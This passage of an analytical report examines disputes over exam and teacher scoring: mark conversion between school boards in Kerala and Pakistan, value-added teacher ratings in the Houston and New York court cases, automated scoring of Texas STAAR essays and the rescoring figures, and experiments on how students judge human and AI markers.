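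The commission's other reforms mostly concern uniform standards. The Sindh boards and several others, including the federal board, have raised the pass mark to 40%, according to Geo News' *New grading policy implemented in Sindh, AJK, federal and other boards* (2026). In Karachi, students who score less than that in any paper now count as "ungraded" (The Express Tribune's *Inter part-I results out as Karachi Board rolls out new grading system*, 2026). Geo News' list does not include the boards of Punjab, the most populous province, so certificates from different Pakistani boards may differ in their pass marks as well as in their marking. A higher pass mark also doesn't reduce the number of near-perfect scores, though harder questions might.

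A change to the subjects that count will matter more to students like Omar. Maqsad says the conversion will include only the five compulsory O levels and three A levels for anyone who finishes O levels in 2026 or later. A levels will then make up three-eighths of the total instead of three-elevenths, so a student who did badly at 16 will have more chance to make up for it.

### Three yardsticks

CBSE and Cambridge students both argued that their syllabuses were harder, but none of these formulas measures syllabus difficulty. Kerala's old formula measured how far students were above or below their own board's average. It helped CBSE students because their board's marks were lower, and it would have helped them just as much if those marks had been lower because the pupils were weaker.

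Kerala's state-board students mostly judged the conversion by the marks on their certificates, and counted any reduction as a loss. That is natural, since a mark seems to belong to the student. But Kerala Kaumudi itself described the state board as generous with marks, and a generous mark is weaker evidence of what a student knows. The local student in Pakistan has a better argument when she points to her rank among those who sat the same papers, although her rank also depends on how strong the others were.

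Kerala already had a common entrance test that could help to settle these disputes. Suppose state-board students who score 200 on it average 270 in their school marks, while CBSE students with the same score average 255. That would suggest the state board is about 15 marks more generous to students of that standard. The comparison would be imperfect, because the test is multiple-choice and students at some schools may get more coaching for it, but it would use evidence about the students who are actually competing.

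The first 2025 ranking hints at what such a comparison might find. Even under the formula that favoured the state board, 12% of the CBSE students reached the top 5,000, compared with 5% of the state-board students. CBSE's applicants may have been stronger on average, or better coached. The ranking combines test scores with school marks, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The Commissioner has both and could publish the averages for each board.

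Pakistan's commission could run a similar check by asking a sample of local and Cambridge students to sit the same exam, much as College Board did when it linked the paper and digital versions of the SAT.

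## Houston and New York: teachers ranked by their pupils' test scores

In the early 2010s many American states and school districts began to score teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved, and some used the scores to decide bonuses and dismissals. Teachers in Houston and New York sued the authorities over these scores.

### How a value-added score works

In value-added scoring, a statistician predicts each pupil's test score from earlier scores, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, averages the differences for each teacher's pupils, and compares teachers by these averages. The method is meant to avoid favouring teachers whose pupils were already doing well, as a ranking by average marks would.

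Suppose Laura teaches five pupils, who take a test marked out of 100. The figures are invented.

| Pupil | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 45 | 52 | +7 |
| Chloe | 58 | 57 | −1 |
| Dev | 66 | 71 | +5 |
| Ella | 74 | 77 | +3 |
| Finn | 97 | 98 | +1 |

Laura's average is +3. If Finn had a migraine that day and scored 78, her average would fall to −1. In a class of 25, the same 20-mark drop would lower the average by only 0.8.

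Finn can beat his prediction by at most three marks, however well Laura teaches him. If she taught five pupils like Finn and they all got full marks, her average would again be +3. A good model lowers its predictions to allow for this, because it bases them on the scores of similar pupils, who couldn't score above 100 either. An average teacher of very able pupils should then get about zero. But an excellent one can't get far above zero, and a few careless slips by her pupils can decide her rank, as such slips decided the ranks of strong students on the June 2018 SAT.

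Houston's school district, the largest in Texas, bought its teacher scores from the software company SAS, which sells the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). This model compares the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the model then divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how far the difference might vary by chance, to produce an index. Teachers with an index of 2 or more are rated "well above", and those from 1 up to 2 are rated "above". Those under −1 are rated "below", and those under −2 "well below". The rest are rated "no detectable difference".

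Suppose three teachers each raise their pupils' scores by an average of three marks, and individual pupils typically score about ten marks above or below what was predicted for reasons unrelated to the teacher.

| Number of pupils | Standard error | Index | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.9 | No detectable difference |
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Above |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Well above |

All three did equally well, but the teacher with ten pupils gets no credit for it. A weak teacher with ten pupils would also escape a low rating. Dividing by the standard error doesn't remove luck either. If the errors follow a bell curve, an exactly average teacher has about a one in six chance of an index below −1 in any year, and about a 2% chance of one below −2.

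### What Houston did with the scores

Houston began using EVAAS in 2007 to award bonuses. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal, and in 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a contract. It classed teachers with an index of −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to remove at least 85% of them, but over the next few years it removed only 20% to 25% a year.

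Houston had already declined to renew 221 teachers' contracts in 2011, for all reasons combined, according to Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012), in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)*. Ravitch (2017), in the blog post *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, claims that Houston dismissed all 221 teachers because of their scores. But a union official told Amrein-Beardsley and Collins that low scores played a part in more than 100 of these cases. The district did not answer their request for the actual number.

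### What Houston's teachers thought of their scores

*Houston, We Have a Problem* (Collins, 2014) reports the fullest survey. In 2012 Collins emailed 6,292 teachers and received 882 complete responses from those whose subjects and grades qualified for EVAAS scores. Nobody knows exactly how many of the 6,292 qualified, so the response rate is known only to be between 14% and 27%. Collins disguises the district's name in the article but identifies it as Houston in the dissertation on which the article is based (Collins, 2012).

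Two-thirds of the teachers disagreed that the reports were simple to use, and 16% agreed. Most (59%) did not use the reports to plan their teaching. Of the 277 teachers who described talking to a principal about their scores, only 13 said the principal could explain what the scores meant or how to improve them.

Of the teachers surveyed, 46% said their scores varied from year to year and 42% said they did not. This does not support Collins's conclusion that a teacher's rating was as unpredictable as a coin toss. More than a third of the teachers had five years of scores, and a fair coin lands the same way five times in a row only once in 16 attempts, so 42% is surprisingly high if the scores were random. However, teachers decided for themselves what counted as consistent. Collins has better evidence in other studies, which found year-to-year correlations of 0.3 to 0.4. With a correlation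 of 0.35, about 61% of the teachers in the top half one year would be in the top half the next, compared with 50% by chance.

Many teachers blamed the variation on which pupils they had. They said gifted pupils had little room to improve, and that pupils moving from Spanish to English lessons did badly on their first tests in English. One teacher wanted to refuse to teach both groups. Others admitted teaching to the test, and some said colleagues cheated.

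Not everyone preferred the older method, in which principals observed lessons. One English teacher said principals gave high ratings to their favourites, and that EVAAS could be a relief for teachers who had fallen out with their principal.

Teachers with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. Union members made up 69% of the sample, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of other teachers, so union membership does not explain the discontent. Collins's dissertation supervisor, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, later testified for the teachers who sued the district.

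Responses to the district's own surveys were milder. In the *2010–2011 ASPIRE Award Survey* (Grier, 2012), 59% of respondents supported performance pay in principle, although 35% said they had little understanding of how the district calculated its bonuses. By the *2012–2013 ASPIRE Award Survey, Spring 2014* (Grier, 2014), support had fallen to 53%, and the share with little understanding had risen to 39%. In that survey, 42% disagreed that the bonus was a fair way to recognise a teacher's effect on pupils' growth, and 30% agreed.

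These surveys went to all school staff, including teaching assistants and others who never received an EVAAS score, and their response rates were only 18% and 26%. The questions also concerned a bonus scheme. In 2012, 80% of respondents had received a bonus, so many had less reason to complain than a teacher who might lose her job.

Amrein-Beardsley and Collins studied four teachers who lost their jobs in 2011. Amrein-Beardsley interviewed each by telephone for about two and a half hours. One teacher had 16 scores from four years, half positive and half negative. In her last year with scores, she got +3.46 in mathematics and +1.81 in reading, and her colleagues chose her as Teacher of the Year. She said nobody had ever explained the scores to her. Another teacher had six scores, all negative, but she taught remedial classes in which some pupils were several years older than their classmates.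 The other two also said they did not understand how the company calculated their scores.

These interviews show how confusing the scores could be for someone whose job depended on them, but they are little evidence of how common that confusion was, because a lawyer chose the cases. The lawyer had hired Amrein-Beardsley as an expert witness for all four teachers.

### The federal ruling in Houston

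The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district in 2014. They accused it of violating their constitutional rights (Education Week, 2017). The district asked the court to throw out the whole case before trial, and on 4 May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith dismissed three of the four claims.

The teachers had argued that the scores were too biased and unstable to be a rational way to identify good teachers. Under American constitutional law, a government policy needs only a loose connection to a legitimate aim, and the judge held that even a "blunt" tool could meet that standard. Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, had conceded that there was "pretty good evidence" linking a teacher's EVAAS score to that teacher's effect on test results.

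The teachers had also called the system unconstitutionally vague. The judge disagreed, because the district had warned them that they could lose their jobs over a low score. Finally, the teachers said principals had to change their observation ratings to match the scores, as some teachers in Collins's survey had also reported. The district denied having such a policy. The judge held that even if it did, the policy would not be the kind of unequal treatment the constitution forbids.

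The surviving claim concerned procedural due process, the right to a fair chance to answer the case against you before the government takes away something that is yours, such as a secure job. The judge relied on a 1982 appeals court ruling about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a laboratory reported cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and the court ruled that this was unfair.

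Houston's teachers were in much the same position. They received a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's teaching that the district credited to them. SAS kept its equations and code secret, even from the district, which did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. Rothstein had seen far more of the code than a teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores.

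A teacher could at least have spotted a wrong name on her list of pupils. In Collins's survey, 17% said they had received scores based on pupils when they were not the teacher of record. But a teacher could not work out how much the mistake had changed her score, and the district would not promptly correct it. The district told teachers that SAS would have to recalculate every score in the district, which would cost money and might change other teachers' results. The judge saw a more serious problem in this. If an error in one teacher's data could change all the other scores, a teacher could not be sure of her own without checking everyone's data.

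The district replied that teachers did not need to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. But a teacher at −2.01 was rated "well below" and one at −1.99 only "below", so a tiny error could change a teacher's rating. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but he said the district should drop the policy if it could not keep them and still treat its teachers fairly.

The ruling let the due process claim go to trial, but the district settled the case in October 2017 before a trial took place. It had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to a union press release republished by Ravitch (2017), the district promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they had no way to test or challenge independently. It also agreed to consult teachers about appraisals and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the national teachers' union, the AFT. The promise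 would still allow dismissals based on a score that teachers could check.

### From 14 points to 1 in New York

Sheri Lederman had taught in Great Neck, a suburb of New York City, since 1997. In 2012–13 the state gave her a growth score of 14 out of 20, which rated her "Effective". The following year her score fell to 1 and she was rated "Ineffective". The year after that, she was rated "Effective" again. She sued the state's education department, which had no procedure for appealing against a score.

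In *Matter of Lederman v King*, Judge McDonough (2016) records that the results of Lederman's pupils changed little from one year to the next. In the first year, 68.75% met the state standard in each subject. In the second, 61.1% met it in English and 72.2% in mathematics, about twice the state average of 31%. These percentages are consistent with classes of 16 and 18 pupils, in which case 11 pupils met the English standard in both years and the number who met the mathematics standard rose from 11 to 13.

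The state answered that Lederman was confusing achievement with growth. New York compared each pupil with others who had similar earlier scores, a method that Education Week (2016) distinguishes from value-added scoring. On that measure, 26 of her 32 pupils did worse than similar pupils elsewhere. Since her class seems to have been much smaller than 32, the figure probably counts some pupils twice, once for each subject.

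The state was right about the distinction, but one pupil's result shows how small the difference between good and bad growth was among the strongest pupils. The pupil had scored at the very top in mathematics the year before, and this time got 64 questions right and two wrong. Lederman received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that pupil.

Seven academics and other specialists supported her. Linda Darling-Hammond of Stanford University said that small classes made the scores less reliable and that the state tests could not measure the growth of pupils already working above their grade. Rothstein and Sean Corcoran, another economist, knew of no research claiming that a score based on a single year was reliable. Aaron Pallas of Columbia University objected that the state fixed the percentage of teachers in each category in advance, so 7% would be rated "Ineffective" even if every pupil in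 New York improved enormously.

Daniel Sherman, an economist at the company that built the model, replied with a comparison of the 100 teachers whose pupils' earlier scores were closest to those of Lederman's pupils.

| Rating | All teachers | The 100 similar teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly effective | 7% | 5% |
| Effective | 77% | 80% |
| Developing | 9% | 12% |
| Ineffective | 7% | 3% |

The judge thought this comparison lacked detail, but it deserved more weight. If the model were strongly biased against teachers of high-performing pupils, more than 3% of this group should have been rated "Ineffective". But the comparison does not explain why Lederman lost 13 points in a year and then recovered. Her small class is a more likely reason than bias, since a few unlucky answers could have changed her score a lot.

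In May 2016 the judge cancelled her score and rating as "arbitrary and capricious". He gave several reasons, including the unexplained fall, her small class and evidence of bias, but found the fixed percentages the most convincing. The percentages are a good reason to object to the word "Ineffective", which suggests a standard that every teacher could meet, but they do not explain her fall from 14 to 1, because they were the same in both years.

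The decision had little direct effect on anyone else. The judge declined to rule on the model as a whole, because the state had already introduced an appeal procedure and suspended the use of such scores in decisions about teachers' jobs until 2019. Lederman had not lost her job or any pay.

### The case for value-added scores

Value-added scores are fairer than raw averages to teachers whose pupils start far behind, and they do not depend on whether a principal likes the teacher. They can also show real differences in teaching. Thomas Kane, an expert for the Houston district, had led a large project in which teachers with higher scores in earlier years again tended to produce larger gains. Classes were randomly assigned to teachers, so the choice of pupils could not explain the result.

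John Friedman, the district's other expert, had worked with Raj Chetty and Jonah Rockoff on a study of more than a million American children. They linked school records to tax records and found that pupils taught by teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. Rothstein has disputed their method, but the study is the best evidence that the scores measure something of lasting value to pupils.

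It is harder to tell whether Houston's pupils benefited. A working paper summarised by NCTQ, a teacher-policy research group, found that ineffective teachers left the district at a higher rate under the new appraisal system. Critics of EVAAS wrote in Phi Delta Kappan, an education magazine, that test results had not improved as the superintendent hoped. Neither finding shows whether the system helped pupils, because a district can lose weak teachers without finding better ones, and many things besides appraisals affect its results. Most of the data in the Chetty study also came from years when teachers' jobs did not depend on the scores. When jobs do depend on them, teachers have more reason to drill pupils for the test or cheat, and a high score may be a weaker sign of what pupils have learned.

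Even if the scores predict pupils' earnings well, a teacher needs to be able to check her own. If SAS mixed up the pupils of two teachers out of 3,000, a study of all 3,000 would find almost exactly the same link between scores and earnings, but one of the two might lose her job because of the other's results. For the due process claim, the judge in Houston likewise counted a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly from the right data, and treated whether it measured good teaching as a separate question.

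Publishing the code would only partly solve this. To check her score, a teacher would also need other people's records, as with England's calculated A levels, and privacy rules would rightly keep most of those from her. An independent expert with access to the code and data could check a disputed score for her, but the district would have to pay for a recalculation when the expert found a mistake.

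### Use in 2025 and 2026

A 2024 New York law ended the requirement to count pupils' test results in teachers' evaluations, but gave districts until the 2031–32 school year to change over, so old and new systems were both in use in 2025 and 2026. Tennessee, which has its own version of EVAAS, still counted value-added scores in evaluations in 2025.

In 2017–18, value-added scoring was one of four ways Texas districts could measure pupils' growth (Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, 2018). Districts can also use it in the Teacher Incentive Allotment, a state scheme that the legislature expanded in 2025. The scheme gives extra money for teachers who do well in classroom observations and whose pupils make good progress. A mistaken score could therefore deny a teacher a pay rise, but would not by itself lead to her dismissal.

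## Texas: software that marks state test essays

Since December 2023, software has marked most of the written answers in Texas's school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The software is a learned model, unlike the calculations in the earlier cases. Pupils take a reading test every year from third grade, when they are about eight, to eighth grade, and then two English tests in high school. A low score can put a pupil in a remedial class, and the state bases each school's A-to-F rating partly on the results.

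The Texas Education Agency redesigned STAAR, the state test, in 2023. Every reading test now includes an essay, and there are six to seven times as many open questions as before, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The agency hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year with the software. Marking everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, a spokesperson told Menchaca (*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, 2026).

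### From marked essays to a scoring rule

A marker gives each essay up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions, such as spelling and grammar. The agency adds two markers' points together, so the maximum is ten. An essay that gets nothing for ideas also gets nothing for conventions.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report, explains how the software imitates these markers. Cambium Assessment, the software's developer, starts with human-marked answers to the same question. A program measures features of the writing, such as sentence structure and paragraphing, and features related to its meaning. For each part of an essay's mark, the company then fits two models that predict the human marks from these features, one to imitate the first marker and one to imitate the second.

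Suppose Rosa writes a fourth-grade essay, and the models give these probabilities for her ideas mark. The figures are invented.

| Ideas mark | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Second model | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% |

The engine calculates the probability of each total from 0 to 6 and awards the most likely one. For Rosa, that is 3, with a probability of 36%. The engine gives her only the number, whereas a teacher who gave her a 3 could also tell her that she had forgotten to write a conclusion.

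### Which answers people mark

Another model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a human's. The agency sends the 10% of answers with the lowest estimates to human markers, and these would probably include an essay like Rosa's. It also sends them answers with many unfamiliar words or an odd pattern of scores, and a random sample of about 10%. The human score then replaces the engine's.

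Shortly after the spring 2024 tests, Cambium refitted the models to that spring's answers and scored everything again, which led to more referrals to human markers. In the end, people decided 28% of the 9.7 million scores. People also mark every answer on the Spanish version of the test.

The engine gives some essays zero under fixed rules, without anyone reading them. These rules would work the same way without a learned model. They apply to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays that are at least 80% copied from the reading passage or the question. In third grade, 9.6% of essays were too short and 5.4% were copied.

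Cambium tested the engine on the random sample. Two human markers gave the same mark for ideas to 60% of the fourth-grade essays, while the two models matched the markers they imitated on 61% and 66%. The engine therefore agrees with a human marker about as often as another human does. This is reassuring about the engine, but the two humans' disagreement on 40% of the essays also shows that an essay's mark depends a good deal on luck.

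### "Does not learn"

Officials have said the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not "learn" from one response to the next. The agency accepted that parts of it could count as AI, according to the Hays Free Press article *STAAR written answers to be graded by computer*.

The difference is real, but this explains it poorly. Chatbots don't usually learn from one conversation to the next either, and Cambium did refit the engine to new answers in 2024. A more relevant difference is that the engine can only choose a score for one particular question. It cannot write anything, and a pupil could not get a better mark by arguing for one.

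The agency has also changed its wording. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how officials "trained" the engine. The 2024 report uses "programmed" and also refers to "programmed human raters". The new wording does not affect any student's mark, and neither did the International Baccalaureate's objection to the word "algorithm".

### Short notice

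The Texas Education Agency announced the change in September 2023, three months before it first used the engine, according to its letter *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024). Gina Hinojosa, a state legislator, wrote to the education commissioner to complain about the lack of warning. A spokesperson replied that the agency had told a committee about its plans in August 2022, The Dallas Express reported. But telling a committee did not amount to notifying schools, and the change surprised many educators.

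The Texas Education Agency did not give fuller explanations until March 2024, when it told districts that it had posted a presentation and a study of how the engine performed on the previous year's answers. That month it also let districts look at December essays that had scored zero. Staff could read the essays, but officials would not discuss the scoring or explain how the rubric (the marking criteria) applied, because they might reuse the questions. A teacher could therefore read a full-page essay that had scored zero without finding out why.

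### Where the zeros came from

The largest rise in zeros came before the agency used the engine, although many people blamed it for an increase in zeros. In 2023, 46% of fourth graders got zero for writing, compared with 2% to 6% in four earlier years, according to Defender Network. People marked all of the 2023 answers, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional education centre.

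The new rubric is a better explanation for the zeros. The agency told NBC DFW, a Dallas television station, that any attempt at the question earned something under the old rubric, but a grammatically perfect essay now gets zero if it is off topic. The questions also changed. An official told KERA News (2024) that pupils now write about a passage they have just read instead of personal topics such as what they did last summer. Despite the zeros, the share of fourth graders who passed the reading test was 78% in 2023, compared with 77% the year before.

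Zeros also became more common in December 2023, when the engine marked its first high school essays. The agency replied that many of these students were retaking the test, so they were probably weaker than the usual test-takers.

Dallas had a more serious case against the engine. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of its fifth graders who scored zero on the essay rose from 25% to 49%, according to WFAA. The rubric was the same in both years, and Superintendent Stephanie Elizalde said "the only other variable that changed" was the computer scorer.

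But the essay question had also changed. In the statewide random sample for 2024, human markers gave zero for ideas to 47% of the fifth-grade essays, while the engine gave zero to 38% of the same essays. Human markers gave more zeros for ideas than the engine on all eight of that spring's essay questions. These figures leave out blank, copied and other answers that earned an automatic zero. Dallas could differ from the state, but human markers would probably have given its fifth graders at least as many zeros as the engine did.

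### What happened when schools asked for a second marking

A district or parent can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The agency may raise the score but never lowers it. In 2025, it charged a $50 fee only if the score did not change. The table combines figures from Menchaca and News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

| | Sent for rescoring | Share raised |
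|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | Over 4,600 | About 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Alpine, a small district, 2025 | 79 | About 37% |
| All Texas, by late July 2025 | About 21,600 | 28% |
| All Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | About 21% |

The state counted 2,758 requests in spring 2024, fewer than the Dallas school district says it made that year. The district may have included other test dates or counted differently.

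Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas sent in 59 students' tests for rescoring, and 22 came back with higher scores. Seven students went from failing English to passing, which let some of them avoid a remedial class. "I knew I should have passed," one student said. "I worked so hard."

### Why the share raised is not an error rate

Suppose the engine marks 10,000 essays, scoring 1,000 too low and 1,000 too high. Teachers request reviews of 400 essays whose scores look too low, and a second marker raises 160 of them. The district reports that 40% of its requests succeeded, although only 10% of all the essays had scores that were too low. The 40% depends on how well teachers spotted mistakes as well as on how often the engine made them. The district learns nothing about the 1,000 scores that were too high, because nobody asked for them to be reviewed.

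The statewide figures fit this explanation. The number of requests tripled and the share that succeeded fell from 28% to 21%, as one would expect if schools had sent the most doubtful answers first.

Ordinary disagreement between markers would also raise many scores when essays are re-marked. In the 2024 random sample, the engine's ideas total for the fourth-grade essay differed from the human total about half the time. If the human total was higher in slightly under half of those cases, re-marking randomly chosen essays and keeping only the increases would raise more than a fifth of the scores.

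The agency prefers a much smaller number, the share of all open-ended reading answers whose scores changed, which was under 0.5% in 2026 according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). This isn't an error rate either, because nobody re-marked most of the answers. The random sample is a better guide, since nobody chose those answers for looking wrong. On the fourth-grade essay, the engine and human markers both gave a total for ideas from 0 to 6. The engine's total matched the human one for 49% of essays, differed by one point for 40% and differed by more for 11%.

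Human markers score only about a quarter of answers, but they had given the original score in 42% of the successful requests in 2026. They get the answers that the engine scores with the lowest confidence, and human markers also disagree with each other more on those, so the 42% figure does not show that they are worse markers than the engine.

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to dismiss. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by four or more points out of ten. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools submitted. Careful selection of which tests to submit could explain some of this, but such large increases suggest that something may have gone wrong with that essay. The 2024 study covers a different question, so it cannot settle the matter, but comparing human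 and engine scores on a random sample of the 2025 essays could.

### The districts lose in court

A group of districts sued the education commissioner in 2024, partly over the scoring engine. An appeal court ruled against them in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was "right". That is a fair response to the overall percentages, but it is less convincing for a four-point difference, especially if several human markers would agree on the higher score.

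The court relied on experts who supported automated scoring. One of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard University, said all the evidence they had reviewed pointed to a real decline in achievement rather than to the scoring system. Ho knows the tests well, but he also sits on a committee that advises Texas on them, and the technical report comes from the company that built the scoring engine. More independent evidence would come from an outside team that re-marked a random sample of answers.

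### Would a human marker have been any better?

One way to sort the complaints is to ask which would remain if the agency had replaced the engine with people who marked equally well and never explained their marks. Most would remain. Schools would still have had little warning, an off-topic essay would still get zero under the rubric, and Rosa still wouldn't know why she got a 3.

The rescoring system would be just as unequal, because a student with a mistaken score would keep it if their district was less willing than Dallas to risk the $50 fee for each score that does not change. Dallas had thousands of answers rescored, and would have owed about $176,000 at that rate for those that did not change in 2025. The principal of Thomas Jefferson, a school where most students come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would risk $50 themselves.

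Texas AFT, a teachers' union, worried that the engine would copy any bias in the human marks it had learned from. Cambium found that the engine's average scores were close to those of human markers for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and White pupils, for poorer pupils and for those still learning English. But this comparison would not reveal a bias that the human markers had against one of these groups, because an engine that copied their marks would produce the same averages.

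The union also feared that teachers would drill pupils in formulaic writing to suit the software. Teachers can do this for human markers too, but a person may recognise a good essay that ignores the formula. The engine would need to score such an essay well despite being trained on few like it, or produce a confidence rating low enough to send it to a human marker. A fault in the engine can also affect every essay on the same question, whereas a harsh marker reads only some of them.

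Most of the people quoted in this dispute are superintendents, officials and union representatives. Their statements are little evidence of how many students mind having software mark their work. Researchers have studied that question more directly in experiments.

### More corrections, and a new test

The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reported that the Texas Education Agency gave about 27,200 students extra credit in September 2026. That was about twice the number of reading scores it had raised through rescoring requests that year. The credit came after experts reviewed questions that students answer by typing a number, word or short phrase. A spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the machine-learning scoring engine had marked none of these answers.

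In summer 2025, state lawmakers were considering a bill to ban AI from marking STAAR's written answers. Elizalde did not necessarily want a ban, but asked for changes that would give families confidence in the system. Later that year the legislature passed House Bill 8, which is due to replace STAAR with three shorter tests a year from 2027–28. If all three include essays, there will be more to mark, and going back to human marking would probably cost even more than the agency currently estimates.

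## Experiments: how students judge human and AI markers

People who complain about a grade have usually received a bad one, as with the essays that Texas schools sent for rescoring, so real disputes make it hard to tell whether students object to the marker or only to the grade. In an experiment, a researcher can randomly assign who gets a good or bad result, or who learns how an AI marker works, and then compare how fair or accurate each group thinks the marking is.

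### A pass or fail at random

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) ran an experiment with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks.

Each worker read a description of the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates for different groups. Some saw nearly equal rates of about 6%. Others saw rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for White workers and 6.4% for Asian workers. The workers then entered their ID numbers, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their records, and were told whether they had passed. The researchers had in fact assigned the results at random, and they told the workers this at the end.

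The 579 workers in the analysis rated the fairness of the process from 1 to 7. Those who failed rated it about 1.0 point lower than those who passed. Workers who saw that the algorithm made four times as many mistakes about women as about men rated it about 0.4 points lower than those who saw equal error rates. Failing therefore mattered about two and a half times as much as seeing the unequal error rates.

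Some of this may have been reasonable, since most of the workers had expected to pass, and someone who knows her work is good has some reason to doubt an algorithm that fails her. But failing also lowered the ratings of workers who had expected to fail, so surprise cannot fully explain the lower ratings.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 students pass an exam and rate the marking 4.5 out of 7, while the other 200 fail and rate it 3.5. The overall average is 4.3, but a reporter who talks only to students who failed will hear an average of 3.5. The exam board could raise the overall average by passing more students, without making the marking fairer.

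Wang and colleagues also varied what they told workers about how the organisation had built and used the algorithm. Publishing details of the algorithm made no clear difference overall, and neither did having staff review each decision. When the error rates were unequal, publishing details added about half a point to the loss in perceived fairness. The researchers suggest that openness may have led people to expect a fairer process. Similarly, in England in 2020, A-level students who understood the published method had more reason to object to it.

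The participants were workers judging a job qualification, and they may not have believed everything they read. Those who failed also lost nothing they already had, whereas a student may lose a university place.

Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, describe a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, who made an automatic marker give some wrong marks on purpose. Students were less likely to notice a mistake when the marker accepted a wrong answer, and they learned less as a result.

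### Chinese students who preferred AI

In 2024 researchers published three studies in which Chinese undergraduates judged AI to be a fairer marker than a teacher. In the first, 172 students read about a spoken English test, a grade for work during a course and a final paper. For each, they rated how fair a teacher and an AI algorithm would be as markers, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Students rated AI markers higher than human ones in all three cases, by 0.30 points for the speaking test, 0.62 for the course grade and 0.28 for the final paper. The gap may have been largest for the course grade because grading students' behaviour in class gives a teacher the most room for favouritism.

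The second study asked 149 students the same questions. It also asked how much useful, accessible information each marker relied on, which the researchers call information transparency. Students rated AI about 1.6 points higher than human markers on this scale. The researchers conclude that transparency is a mediator, meaning that students think AI is fairer because they think it is more transparent. This is surprising, since few students could say how an AI system arrives at a grade. They may have been thinking of fixed criteria that apply to everyone, and not of how the software works.

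For the final paper, students rated the teacher about half a point fairer than AI once the researchers allowed for perceived transparency. (The article's text gives this figure a minus sign, which would favour AI, but the confidence interval and the other figures show that it should be positive.) Students may have valued something in a teacher's judgement of an essay but given more weight to AI's apparent openness. However, the researchers measured transparency without varying it, so a student who liked AI for some other reason might have rated it highly for both transparency and fairness.

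The third study varied whether the marker would explain the grade. Half of its 145 students read that the marker would add an explanatory note, and half read that there would be no explanation. The table gives their average fairness ratings.

| Scenario | Teacher, no explanation | AI, no explanation | Teacher, with explanation | AI, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking test | 3.63 | 4.40 | 5.70 | 6.03 |
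| Course grade | 3.79 | 4.43 | 5.75 | 5.96 |
| Final paper | 3.97 | 4.50 | 5.87 | 5.90 |

Explaining the grade added 1.4 to 2.1 points to students' ratings, while replacing the teacher with AI added less than 0.8. Students also rated a teacher who explained the grade well above an AI system that did not.

The researchers call explanation a moderator because it changed how much the choice of marker mattered. They report no significant difference between teacher and AI when there was an explanation, but their test statistic for the speaking test (t = 2.42) would normally count as significant. Still, the gap narrowed in all three scenarios and almost disappeared for the final paper.

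### What a hypothetical scenario leaves out

None of these students received a grade, so the studies cannot show how students would react to a bad grade from AI, or whether they would forgive one from a teacher more easily.

The scenarios also included the promise of an explanation but not its text, so students could imagine a clear and convincing one. Real feedback can be less satisfying, as in the trial by Orgill and colleagues, where 16 of the 97 students who commented on an AI marker complained that its feedback was unclear.

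The two versions of the speaking test differed in format as well as marker, since students would talk to a computer in the AI version and face to face with a teacher in the other. A nervous student might prefer the computer without thinking its marks were fairer.

AI marking was also still uncommon in China, so many students were probably comparing teachers whose faults they knew with a system they had to imagine. It is hard to say whether students elsewhere would answer the same way. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies of how fair people think algorithms are. Twenty-three of them took place in the United States and only one in China, apart from a few that covered several countries.

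### Telling students how the marker works

Orgill and colleagues tested a real AI marker on 155 students in an introductory programming course at an American university. For a little extra credit, the students read short pieces of code and explained in plain English what each did. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, marked their explanations and suggested improvements.

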